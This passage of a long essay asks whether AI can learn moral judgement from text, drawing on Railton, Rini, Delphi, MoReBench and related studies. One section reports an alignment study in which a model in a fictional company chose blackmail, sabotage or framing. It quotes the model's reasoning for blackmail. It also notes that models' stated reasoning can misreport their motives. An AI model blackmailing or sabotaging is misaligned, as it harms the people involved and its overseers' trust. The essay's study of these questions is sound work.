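Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, raised a similar possibility before chatbots were in wide use. He noted that language programs seemed to be learning grammar and meaning from large bodies of text by fairly general methods, with no grammar built in. He asked whether machines could learn the morally relevant structure of human interactions in the same way, and he thinks that children do something like it. A baby depends on the adults around her, so she benefits from predicting what they will do. To do that well, she has to represent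 what they want and believe, even when she wants or believes something different. She ends up with something like a map of her social surroundings that is not centred on herself. Moral judgement needs such a map too, because it requires recognising harm to other people as harm.

Railton supports this account with polls of his ethics students at the University of Michigan. He asked about the two standard trolley cases, in which you divert the trolley (Switch) or push a man in front of it (Footbridge), and about three others. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large man standing on the loop. In Beckon, you beckon to a man across the track, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it with his body. In Wave, you wave five workers off the track, and a bystander who sees the gesture steps into the trolley's path.

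| Case | Students' usual verdict | Trust in a roommate who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | about 80% would act | mostly unchanged |
| Loop | about 80% would act | mostly unchanged |
| Wave | 70–90% would act | mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | about 75% would not | mostly lower |
| Beckon | 60–70% would not | mostly lower |

Loop fits poorly with Mikhail's proposal that people apply an unspoken rule against using someone as a means, since most students would divert the trolley even though the man on the loop is a means. Beckon fits poorly with the idea that people merely recoil from physical force. Railton suggests that students instead imagine what sort of person would do such a thing. He admits that classroom polls are only suggestive, and the answers about trust may just restate the verdicts. But if he is right, moral verdicts draw heavily on knowledge of character, and novels and gossip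 contain a great deal of it.

Railton does not think machines could learn everything by reading. In his account, an infant trusts her own senses and the people near her before she has evidence that they are reliable, and becomes choosier as some of them let her down. She also starts out cooperative, and as a toddler will help a stranger finish a task without reward. Railton wants machines to begin with similar dispositions and to learn as apprentices and partners, for example by working out with other drivers how to get through a crowded car park. He doubts that they would need human feelings for this, because companies and governments can make and keep commitments without having any. His chapter is therefore good support for the claim that general learning can produce moral judgement, but weaker support for the claim that text alone can.

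### What a reader has not lived through

The case against using text in place of an upbringing is that its writers and intended readers shared experiences a language model has never had, such as being hungry, having a promise broken, or facing a sister at breakfast after eating her cookie.

People who write about moral problems often leave out what their readers already know. A letter about a stolen wedding ring seldom explains why the ring matters beyond its price. A model has to infer this from people's reactions, and often it can, since people write very differently about stolen rings and stolen umbrellas. It has less evidence about judgments so obvious that people rarely write them down. Few people post a question about whether it was all right to feed their baby, or whether a massacre would be justified if it created jobs.

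People may also judge a written case differently from a real one. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a critique of machine moral judgement, cites an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas one way when they read them and another way when they had to act in virtual reality. A learner given only the written answers would learn the judgements people make when reading. Those aren't obviously worse than the judgements people make when acting, but a child sees how people act as well.

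In *Raising good robots* (2017), an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Regina Rini contrasts two views of morality. On the "Celestial" view, which she finds in Plato and Kant, moral truths hold for any rational being. On the "Organic" view, which runs from Aristotle through Hume to Bernard Williams, morality grows out of the nature of the creatures that live by it. Robots will probably not be born or grow old, and they will not have ancestors in the way that people do. If the Organic view is right, a machine left to itself would develop concerns of its own. Rini imagines robots that are as careful with sofas as people are with babies, and whose explanation for this makes no sense to anyone.

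Rini thinks people could train machines to share human judgements, so this doesn't support the third step, although it sounds as if it does. She questions whether people should. A machine able to reflect might one day ask why it holds a morality suited to a different kind of creature, and the honest answer would be that this was convenient for its makers. Her example of a hard case also suggests how a machine might cope without having lived a human life. A pianist with gangrene says she would rather die than lose her hand, and a robot surgeon has to understand why. Like most human surgeons, the robot has never played the piano. Human surgeons rely on what patients tell them and on having wanted something badly themselves, while the machine would have only what patients and others have said.

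Rini's account of parenting points to a more serious gap. In her view, a good parent is someone a child can argue with about what to do. The parent gives reasons, listens to the child's, and expects her to answer for her choices. The child should grow into someone who can explain what she believes is right, even if her parents disagree. During pretraining, a model processes many arguments of this kind but takes part in none of them, so no one replies to it or expects it to answer for its choices. This must matter for learning to give reasons and to change one's mind, though it probably matters less for learning that people consider it wrong to take a sister's cookie.

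A system that learns from people can also learn the wrong things. De Kai, in *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*, argues that nobody can hardwire ethics into a machine that learns, any more than into a child, because such machines pick up the culture around them, and that we should therefore nurture them well. Rini cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was praising photographs of Hitler within hours. Tay shows that learning from people is not the same as being well brought up, but it is a poor guide to models that learn from a much wider range of writing, because it learned from whoever chose to talk to it.

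### Quixote goes to the pharmacy

Researchers were trying to replace upbringing with text before language models could do much. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) announced Quixote, a system by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison that used stories to teach a simulated agent how people behave. In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Harrison says that demonstrating every value to a machine would take people far too long, whereas many stories already exist and are full of the values people care about.

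In the best-known test, which Rodriguez describes in *Worried about killer robots?*, an agent had to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. An agent rewarded only for getting home quickly with the medicine has no reason not to rob the pharmacy. An earlier program, Scheherazade, had collected simple plots from people online and worked out acceptable orders of events. Quixote turned these into a reward signal, and the agent then learned by trial and error in a small simulated world. It went to the bank, withdrew money and paid for the medicine.

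Suppose the agent gets 100 points for getting home with the medicine and loses one for each move. Robbery takes 10 moves and scores 90, while paying takes 25 moves and scores 75, so the agent steals. If the agent also gets five points for each of four steps found in the stories, such as withdrawing the money and standing in line, paying scores 95 and the agent pays. But if the bank is six moves farther away, paying scores 89 and the agent goes back to robbery. Larger rewards would make the agent pay more reliably, but the scores would still leave out the pharmacist and what she loses.

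Riedl told Science Friday that Quixote's stories were very simple and "really kind of procedures", such as John walking to the bank and waiting for the teller. He also told WABE that AI could not yet really understand novels and films. Quixote's stories were closer to instructions than to the quarrels and apologies that make text look like a substitute for an upbringing. The system predates large language models, and was more a test of whether stories could shape an agent's conduct than of whether they could teach moral judgement.

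### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online and let anyone ask it whether an act was wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training. Rini, who had written about raising robots, is a co-author. The researchers started with UNICORN, a version of Google's pretrained language model T5 that had been further trained on common-sense questions. They then fine-tuned it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that paid online workers had made about everyday situations.

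Most of these judgements, about 1.5 million, come from a single earlier dataset that pairs acts with short verdicts and rules of thumb. Talat and colleagues note that much of this material originally came from Reddit, particularly from a forum where people describe their quarrels and ask whether they behaved badly. Delphi's training data was therefore roughly the kind of writing that the case for learning from text relies on, with verdicts attached.

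On examples from the Norm Bank that it had not seen in training, Delphi's verdict matched the human one 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model with no such training, matched it 60.2% of the time. Delphi also handled some changes of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues concluded that text from the web does not give a model enough moral sense, and that developers have to teach it explicitly.

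Their later figures suggest a different reading. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-3 reached 82.8% once the prompt included some worked examples. There were a few dozen at most, too few to teach morality, though they can show what sort of answer the questioner wants. The paper also reports that Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, which is at most about 1,700 judgements. Training on the full set, a thousand times as many, raised the score by a little over six points. Delphi apparently had most of what it needed to pass this test before its moral training began, though some of that may have come from earlier training on common-sense questions rather than from pretraining.

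This is the most direct evidence here against the third step as it applies to verdicts, but it has limits. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so they shared the same common topics and phrasing, much as the photographs in the tank story shared the same weather. Most of the test cases were also about ordinary life, where people largely agree.

The journal version also tested two later OpenAI models without worked examples. GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that general training, even with efforts to align the model, does not let it fully predict human moral judgement. The comparison is not quite fair to the newer models, because Delphi was trained on answers from the same pool of people who supplied the correct ones. A model without that training has to guess their answers, such as that drinking soy milk with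 a soy allergy is bad. Talat and colleagues object that this is health advice and hardly a moral verdict. A model that answered differently would therefore be marked wrong without having made a moral mistake.

OpenAI has since replaced all three of these models, and Delphi is built on an even older language model. The scores show what models had learned from text by about 2023, but they don't establish an upper limit for the models of 2026.

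### The stolen giraffe

Members of the public soon found questions that Delphi answered badly. The blog AI Weirdness reported that Delphi rated stealing a giraffe from the zoo as wrong, but as okay "if it's a really awesome giraffe" or if the sign said it was a giraffe. Adding "if I really want to" made Delphi approve of all sorts of crimes, including murder. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers had seen similar trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

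These failures seem to conflict with the researchers' own tests. Jiang and colleagues (the journal version) wrote 259 situations in which they added context to a simple act, and found that Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's. Many of the additions were morally relevant, such as a child in danger. In ordinary writing, people who add an "if" clause to a description of a crime are usually offering an excuse, and often a fair one. A model could learn from this that such clauses tend to make an act more acceptable. It would then do well when the excuse was good, but badly when the excuse was irrelevant, such as the quality of the giraffe.

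Another of the blog's examples fits this explanation. Delphi rated looking at three plush giraffes "without apologizing" as rude. AI Weirdness suggests that Delphi treated the mention of a missing apology as a sign that someone had expected one. That is a sensible inference about what people write, but it gave a silly verdict here because the questioner was not writing as people normally do. A model trained on text primarily learns how people talk about wrongs, and when a sentence is odd enough, this can be a poor guide to which acts are wrong.

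The wrong answers that people got from Delphi matter because the cases are so simple. A child of six would not need a large sample to see that the giraffe still belongs to the zoo. The number of wrong answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public had put more than four million questions to Delphi by the time of the revised preprint, and many visitors were trying to make it fail. Even at the 7.2% error rate from the official test, that many questions would have produced about 288,000 wrong answers.

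Some of them also concern acts that nobody needs to discuss. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi could go wrong on "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The Norm Bank had few such questions, presumably because people rarely ask them. To fix this, the team paid people to judge questions that the online version had got wrong, and trained an improved model, Delphi+, on their answers.

The researchers also built a hybrid system that breaks a question into parts. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it collects separate verdicts on the genocide, on achieving a greater good and on several rewordings of the whole. It adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", then looks for the set of answers that contradict one another least. This should reduce the effect of a single misleading phrase, but the rules were chosen by people, not learned from the examples.

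### Whose verdicts

Children learn moral common sense from particular people in a particular place, and Delphi learned it mainly from educated white Americans who did small paid tasks online. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) adapted standard questionnaires about moral outlook and gave them to Delphi. Its answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, and ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. Fraser and colleagues point out that younger Americans also rely mainly on autonomy, while older people and many other cultures give more weight to community and religion. They conclude that Delphi generally reflected the moral outlook of the people who had labelled its examples.

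Delphi had learned a little about customs in other countries. According to Jiang and colleagues, it rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. An American child who moves to Delhi may make the same mistake, and someone will probably correct her. Delphi got no such correction and would have given the same answer the next day.

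The team also tested whether Delphi's verdicts affirmed the same rights for everyone. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, making 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's verdicts disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the statements concerned groups defined by wealth or class, especially poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have reflected the fact that poor people do not always enjoy these rights in practice, which would be a different failing from denying that they should have them. A one-word verdict does not provide enough information to distinguish the two.

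Talat and colleagues think that better data would not solve the underlying problem. Averaging many people's guesses gives a good estimate of an ox's weight because there is a true weight to estimate, but averaging moral opinions gives the majority's view, which may be unjust. They mention hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe, where a model trained on local opinion could learn the same prejudice. They also say that a society's norms change through argument, and that nobody can argue with a system like Delphi or hold it to account. In their view, such a system is unsafe however accurate it becomes. They would rather build safety features into machines, like seat belts in a car, than have machines pass moral judgement.

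This is a strong objection to letting Delphi decide anything. It bears less directly on whether a machine can know what people count as wrong, since predicting the majority's verdict is a way of knowing that. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of particular people's judgements, which the researchers do not necessarily endorse. But moral common sense is supposed to work in cases the majority has not considered, and people sometimes show it by disagreeing with everyone around them. Even three- and four-year-olds can object to a teacher's harmful rule. Fine-tuning on a majority's verdicts gives a model no practice at such disagreement. Pretraining text at least includes dissenting views, such as the many writings of abolitionists.

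### Machines that read and machines that do not

For a system trained on human text, the third step is largely wrong about ordinary verdicts, because such a system does have a background. The tests of Delphi suggest that even by 2021 this background accounted for most of a system's ability to tell everyday right from wrong as the annotators saw it. The step is still partly right where there is little relevant text, as with strangely worded excuses, acts too monstrous for anyone to discuss, and the customs of people who write little or whose writing the developers did not collect. More text and more correction should help with the awesome giraffe, but they will help less with a custom that nobody has written down.

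For systems that learn without human text, this step of the argument holds almost completely. Before Quixote added the stories, nothing in the pharmacy agent's task distinguished buying from stealing except the number of moves. More practice would not have helped, because no one in the simulation ever objected to robbery. Rini makes a related point about AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. A program can get better at Go by training itself because the rules determine who has won, but it can't train itself in morality the same way because people have no agreed way to score it.

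A system of this second kind might take its moral judgments from one that has learned from text. Jiang and colleagues mention that researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful acts. This is easiest in a game that already describes everything in words. A robot in a real shop would first have to turn its camera footage into a sentence, and would need enough knowledge to include the fact that nobody had paid. If the sentence is only "carrying a box out of a shop", even a system that judges sentences perfectly will not flag the act as wrong.

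## Knowing why an act is wrong

Delphi excused stealing a giraffe if the giraffe was awesome enough, a mistake that nobody who knew why stealing is wrong would make. The fourth step of the argument is that every machine that learns from examples is like Delphi in that it may give many correct verdicts but does not know what makes them correct. Whether that is true depends partly on what "knowing why" means.

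### Understanding and taking someone's word for it

The philosopher Alison Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. A girl who understands why it was wrong to take a cookie can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also conclude from the explanation that taking the cookie was wrong, and when the facts change so that the explanation no longer applies, she can draw the new conclusion herself.

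Knowing why an act is wrong takes more than knowing the reason. Suppose a boy's grandmother, whom he has good reason to trust, tells him that copying a classmate's essay is wrong because it is a kind of stealing. He now knows that copying is wrong, and he can repeat the reason if his teacher asks. But he may not understand how anyone can steal an essay that its author still has, or be able to tell whether quoting two lines with the author's name is also stealing.

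Most people would take someone else's word for the time of a train, but many philosophers find it odd to settle a moral question that way. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) surveys the possible explanations, including that people should try to reach moral judgements through understanding, or that relying on others damages one's own character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses Robert Hopkins's view that people can get moral knowledge from others, but that some further norm counts against relying on it.

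Others see little wrong with taking moral advice on trust. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees that another person's word gives knowledge without understanding, but denies that people would do better to ignore reliable advice. A man who does not know whether to tell his dying mother about a family quarrel may well do better to ask a wise friend than to work it out alone. If so, a machine with reliable moral knowledge might not need moral understanding.

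This reply works as long as the adviser is available and the machine knows when to ask. The boy could ask his grandmother again about the two quoted lines, but only if he realizes that the author's name might matter. If he doesn't mention the name, her answer will be about a different case. Developers have the same difficulty with a machine that must act in situations they did not foresee. The machine needs some basis for judging new cases reliably, and the obvious candidate is an understanding of why acts are wrong.

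In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa rejects the contrast, arguing that moral understanding simply is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. Someone who has had a treasured thing stolen may understand theft better than someone who has only read about it. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, the abstract of a talk, also argues that moral understanding must involve more than grasping reasons.

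If understanding requires having felt a loss, or belonging to a community whose members answer to one another for what they do, a language model presumably lacks it, whatever it writes. The second requirement is close to Rini's picture of a good upbringing. Tests can show whether people with these experiences judge new cases better than the model does. If they don't, the model's lack of such experiences may still matter a great deal for whether it deserves praise, but will not lead it to a wrong verdict.

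### Four changes to the story

Hills's account suggests testing for understanding by changing the facts that a reason depends on. Suppose a boy takes one of his sister's cookies without asking. One learner has only noticed that phrases like "took a cookie" and "without asking" go with blame. Another has learned the rule "never take other people's things without asking". A third understands that the cookies are the sister's to keep or give away, and that her brother took one without letting her decide.

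| Change to the story | Learner that tracks words | Learner that tracks the rule | Learner that tracks the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cookies are the boy's own | Wrong | Fine | Fine |
| His sister has labelled the jar "help yourself" | Wrong | Wrong | Fine, because she has already agreed |
| She would gladly give him one | Wrong | Wrong | Hardly wrong, but he should tell her |
| A starving brother needs it and she is out | Wrong | Wrong | He should take it and tell her later |

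People may disagree about whether it is wrong for the brother to take one from a sister who would gladly have given it to him, since she might still want him to ask. A learner that tracks why taking is wrong can at least identify what they disagree about, and why it matters whether the owner is a sister or a stranger. If the brother is starving, the original reason still applies but his hunger outweighs it, so the learner also needs some idea of how serious the theft is.

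All four changes make the act more acceptable, which is a weakness of the list. A system that became more lenient whenever someone added a detail would get every case right, and Delphi did something like this with the giraffe. A fair test therefore needs changes that should make no difference, such as an especially delicious cookie. It also needs misleading changes, such as a "help yourself" label that the boy wrote himself, and thefts described without the usual words, as in "he finished what she had been saving for Sunday".

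A learner could also pass by adding exceptions to its rule, such as "unless the owner has put up a sign" and "unless somebody is starving". With enough exceptions, its answers on any fixed list of cases would match those of a learner that tracks the reason. The tester then faces the underdetermination problem too, because the answers fit both learners. The tester can only keep inventing cases the learner has not seen, and grow more confident each time the learner gets them right.

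### Grading the reasons a model gives

Researchers have mostly tested something easier than knowing why an act is wrong. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. They think existing evaluations focus too much on whether a model's verdicts match people's, and too little on the quality of its reasoning. Kilov and colleagues add that many tests point out the morally relevant features in advance. The table above has the same fault, because it mentions the label on the jar but leaves out irrelevant details such as the colour of the kitchen.

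Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, graded the reasoning itself. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something critically important. A language model then judged which criteria another model's written reasoning met.

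The 14 models, all from 2025, did best at avoiding illegal or harmful advice, satisfying 81% of those criteria on average. They satisfied 53% of the criteria for identifying the relevant considerations and 48% of those for explaining how the considerations relate to one another. (These are averages of the individual models' scores, and the paper's discussion gives somewhat lower figures.) In one dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to make the connection that relying on an AI chess tutor could weaken pupils' independent thinking and so worsen their results in their next tournament.

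Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the criteria favoured particular verdicts. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests little bias. Even these arguments, at around 500 words each, scored well below the maximum of 1, so missing many criteria does not in itself show poor understanding.

Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the models are better than these scores suggest. They had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of the content of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own instructions. After they used language models to rewrite those criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from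 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that models can list what matters in a dilemma. However, a model with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) also covered 81% of the experts' content. It seems likelier that writing such lists takes little understanding than that tiny models understand morality nearly as well as the largest ones. "Consider how the owner would feel", for example, is a sensible remark about almost any theft, and general criteria are easier to satisfy with general remarks. Zhu and Lazar leave open whether the models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

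A model can also reach the same verdict as people for a different reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a toll booth case in which someone offers an excuse involving a stolen car. People and models all rejected the excuse. Most people rejected it as irrelevant to the duty in question, while every model tested classified the case as morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. A test that recorded only verdicts would have shown perfect agreement.

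### Details that should and should not matter

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, who distinguished moral performance from moral competence, want tests that change the details of a case. As UAB explains their reasoning, lying to your wife is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The party should affect a competent model's judgment, but the day should not. Models have also processed most of the standard moral test questions along with the published answers, so the team wants new, deliberately awkward ones, such as a case involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

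The team also recommends repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Joshua May, one of the philosophers on the team, does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The proposal describes how to look for moral competence but does not report a test that would settle whether AI systems have it.

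Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested one half of this idea, whether morally irrelevant details affect a model's judgments. They put short emotional texts or pictures before moral questions, leaving out anything extreme enough to excuse someone from ordinary duties. An unpleasant text might describe a foul smell, and a pleasant one a picnic. The questions included everyday cases from Delphi's training data and quarrels that people had posted on Reddit.

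Unpleasant texts generally made the models judge other people more harshly and made them less likely to choose the right act themselves. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, whose probability of choosing the right act in clear cases fell by over 30% on average. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered that probability, so much of the drop may have come from adding any text. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, showed no significant shift on either the everyday cases or the Reddit quarrels. Shaw and colleagues point out that irrelevant things, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, seem to affect people's moral behaviour too.

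A model needs to ignore distractions but still respond to details that matter, such as the "help yourself" label. Suppose one model gives a 90% probability that taking the cookie is wrong, 92% when the story also mentions a foul smell, and 15% when the jar has its label. Another model also starts at 90% but drops to 60% with either addition. The first model responds strongly to the label and barely to the irrelevant smell, while the second responds equally to both. A test must make both changes to the same story to show this difference.

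It isn't always clear which details ought to matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test that keeps the physical consequences of an act fixed while spelling out its benefits, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or changing the relationships between the people involved. A vivid description doesn't change how many people are hurt. But a woman may owe her brother something that she doesn't owe a stranger, so a model that changes its verdict when the relationship changes may be judging well.

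Children as young as three or four pass a test of this sort when they say that a teacher's permission affects whether certain clothes are acceptable but not whether hitting is. A language model's answers to the same questions would be weaker evidence, because its training data probably included accounts of those interviews. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the distinction inside 14 small models instead. They wrote pairs of phrases in which one was better than the other by some standard. A moral pair might contrast comforting a crying child with mocking one, while other pairs concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence. They then copied the output of a model's components from one phrase to the other to find which components changed its verdict.

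The components that mattered for moral verdicts mattered about as much for other kinds of verdicts. Yet the models could tell the kinds apart. After five example sentences, they picked the same standard as human annotators for 81% to 92% of the prompts. When Liga and colleagues removed the information about the moral category from eight of the models, the preference for the morally better phrase fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them.

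So these models can classify a matter as moral, but this classification has little effect on their verdicts. This does not necessarily mean that they lack understanding. Mocking a crying child is wrong because it hurts the child, and a person can see that without first deciding whether it is a question of morals or manners. Some psychologists think that people also use a single general ability to judge both. The experiment did not test whether the models would still judge mocking the child to be wrong if an adult allowed it.

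### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

A model may give good reasons for a verdict without having used them to reach it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Aryan Kasat, Smriti Singh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 600 answers that models gave to six moral dilemmas. They classified the answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. They infer that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners, whether or not they reason maturely. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models have no childhood in which to pass through stages, so a high placement may show only that they are fluent in the language of rights and principles.

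Kasat and colleagues found that some models gave high-minded reasons but made cruder choices. This mismatch is harder to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. Two people may both steal food for a starving family, one because of a principle about human life and the other because he expects to get away with it, so the choice alone doesn't reveal a stage. Across all 13 models, though, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated.

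Better evidence comes from studies of the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such reasoning can misrepresent what led to the answer. Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025 with two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. People also sometimes misreport their reasons, if psychologists are right that people often judge first and find reasons afterwards. But people who know someone can usually compare what that person says with years of their conduct.

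The order of a model's written reasoning gives a rough clue to whether it reflects how the model reached its verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check for "early commitment", in which a model settles on a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before it has examined the other side. Anything it writes after that may only justify the verdict, but it may also accurately describe the model's reasons, since the model had processed the whole story before it began writing.

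Changing the story tests a model's reasons more directly. If a model condemned the boy because the cookies were his sister's, it should stop condemning him when they are his own. In the toll-booth case, a tester could replace the stolen car with one the driver had borrowed with permission. Someone who rejected the excuse as irrelevant should still reject it, but a model reacting to the theft might now accept it.

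A verdict that stays the same when a detail is removed is harder to interpret than one that changes. If a boy took his sister's cookie and lied about it, a model may judge him wrong for both reasons. Removing the lie would then leave the verdict unchanged, even though the lie was one of the reasons for it. Testers can reduce this problem by removing the reasons one at a time and then together, or by measuring how wrong the model rates the act.

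In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check for unexpected behaviour in general. Their system edits a prompt and observes whether the behaviour changes. They then asked AI agents to predict the results, and agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than agents that had only read the conversation. For now, editing the case seems to be a better way to find the reason a model acted on than asking the model or reading its internal activity.

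### Training on reasons

Parents who explain why an act hurts someone give a child more to learn from than parents who only punish, and some developers now train models in a similar way. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of safety rules and how to reason about them before it answers. This training could produce any of the three learners in the cookie table, since a model can quote a rule without understanding its purpose. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and it uses documents about the constitution in training.

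In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used the company's own models to compare training on explanations with training on examples of good behaviour. In their tests, a model working on its own in a fictional company could further its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases on average.

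They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then gave the model extra instructions about its values to produce new examples, and removed those instructions before training. In these examples, the AI system still behaved well but was more likely to discuss the ethics of what it was doing. Training on the best version of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every set contained 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

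The researchers got an equally large improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations never required the model to resist a temptation itself, so it had to apply what it had learned about other people's choices to its own. This resembles the last of Hills's abilities. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

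However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. The instructions behind the best examples also told the model to oppose deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the examples may have taught different values as well as better explanations. A cleaner experiment would keep the behaviour and values the same and change only whether the explanation was good, bad or missing. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages that, and they tested mainly small and medium-sized models.

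It is also unclear how much the model learned about why blackmail is wrong, because it seems to have known a good deal already. Kutasov and colleagues quote the kind of reasoning that models often produced when they chose blackmail before the new training. The model notes that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and calls it an ethical grey area. It then gives this objection too little weight and goes ahead, reasoning that its goal is important and "the stakes are high".

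## Knowing how wrong an act is

A model that recognises an act as blackmail and does it anyway may have misjudged how serious it is. According to the fifth step of the argument, a machine that learned from examples would make this sort of mistake because it would not have learned how wrong an act is.

A learner may only partly know how wrong an act is. It may be able to rank wrongs but not tell a slightly worse act from a far worse one. Or it may know how much worse one act is than another but have little idea what good could outweigh either.

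### Cookies, cars and killings

Two learners can give the same correct answer every time they are asked which of two acts is worse, yet act differently because they disagree about how much worse it is. Suppose one learner scores stealing a cookie at 1, stealing a car at 2 and killing someone at 3, while another scores them at 1, 1,000 and 10 million. Both try to keep the total as low as possible. A gang is about to steal two cars, and the learner can stop them only by shooting their leader. The first learner shoots him, because the killing adds 3 and the thefts would add 4. The second lets the gang take the cars, because the thefts add only 2,000 and the killing would add 10 million.

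A learner also has to know how a wrong compares with the harm it would prevent. A man whose son is bleeding badly may take a neighbour's car to get him to hospital, but he may not take it because he is late for work. A learner could misjudge both cases even if it knew exactly how much worse it is to steal a car than a cookie, because it also has to know how theft compares with a child's life and with a morning's pay.

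(Adding up scores may itself be a mistake. If a cookie scores 1 and a killing 10 million, then ten million and one stolen cookies are worse than a killing, and many people would say that no number of cookies could be.)

### What the labels "wrong" and "fine" leave out

Suppose a learner scores acts by seriousness, with zero for acts that are not wrong. From an example labelled "wrong", it can learn only that the act's score is above zero. If a million examples label theft, assault and murder as wrong, the learner can give these acts any positive scores and still fit every label, even if it scores theft above murder.

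Comparisons help a learner rank acts by how wrong they are, but don't show how much worse one act is than another. Even if people say which is worse for every possible pair of acts, the learner can square all its scores, or take their logarithms, without changing any of its answers.

Verdicts give some information about how wrong an act is when the act also does some good. Delphi rated killing a bear as okay to save a child but wrong to please one. If an act is okay whenever the good it does exceeds the wrong, these verdicts imply that the wrong of killing the bear outweighs the good of pleasing a child but not the good of saving one. That leaves a very wide range, but verdicts on further cases, such as killing the bear to save a dog or a barn, could narrow it. Trade-offs at the extremes, such as genocide for the sake of jobs, are harder to measure this way because few people ask about them.

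A pretrained model also has evidence from its training text that labels don't provide. People write that one thief got a fine and another got ten years in prison, or that a woman forgave her husband's lie but not his affair. Such writing reflects how much worse one act is than another, as well as which is worse, provided that the writers have a reasonably consistent view of how large the differences are.

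### How far people agree

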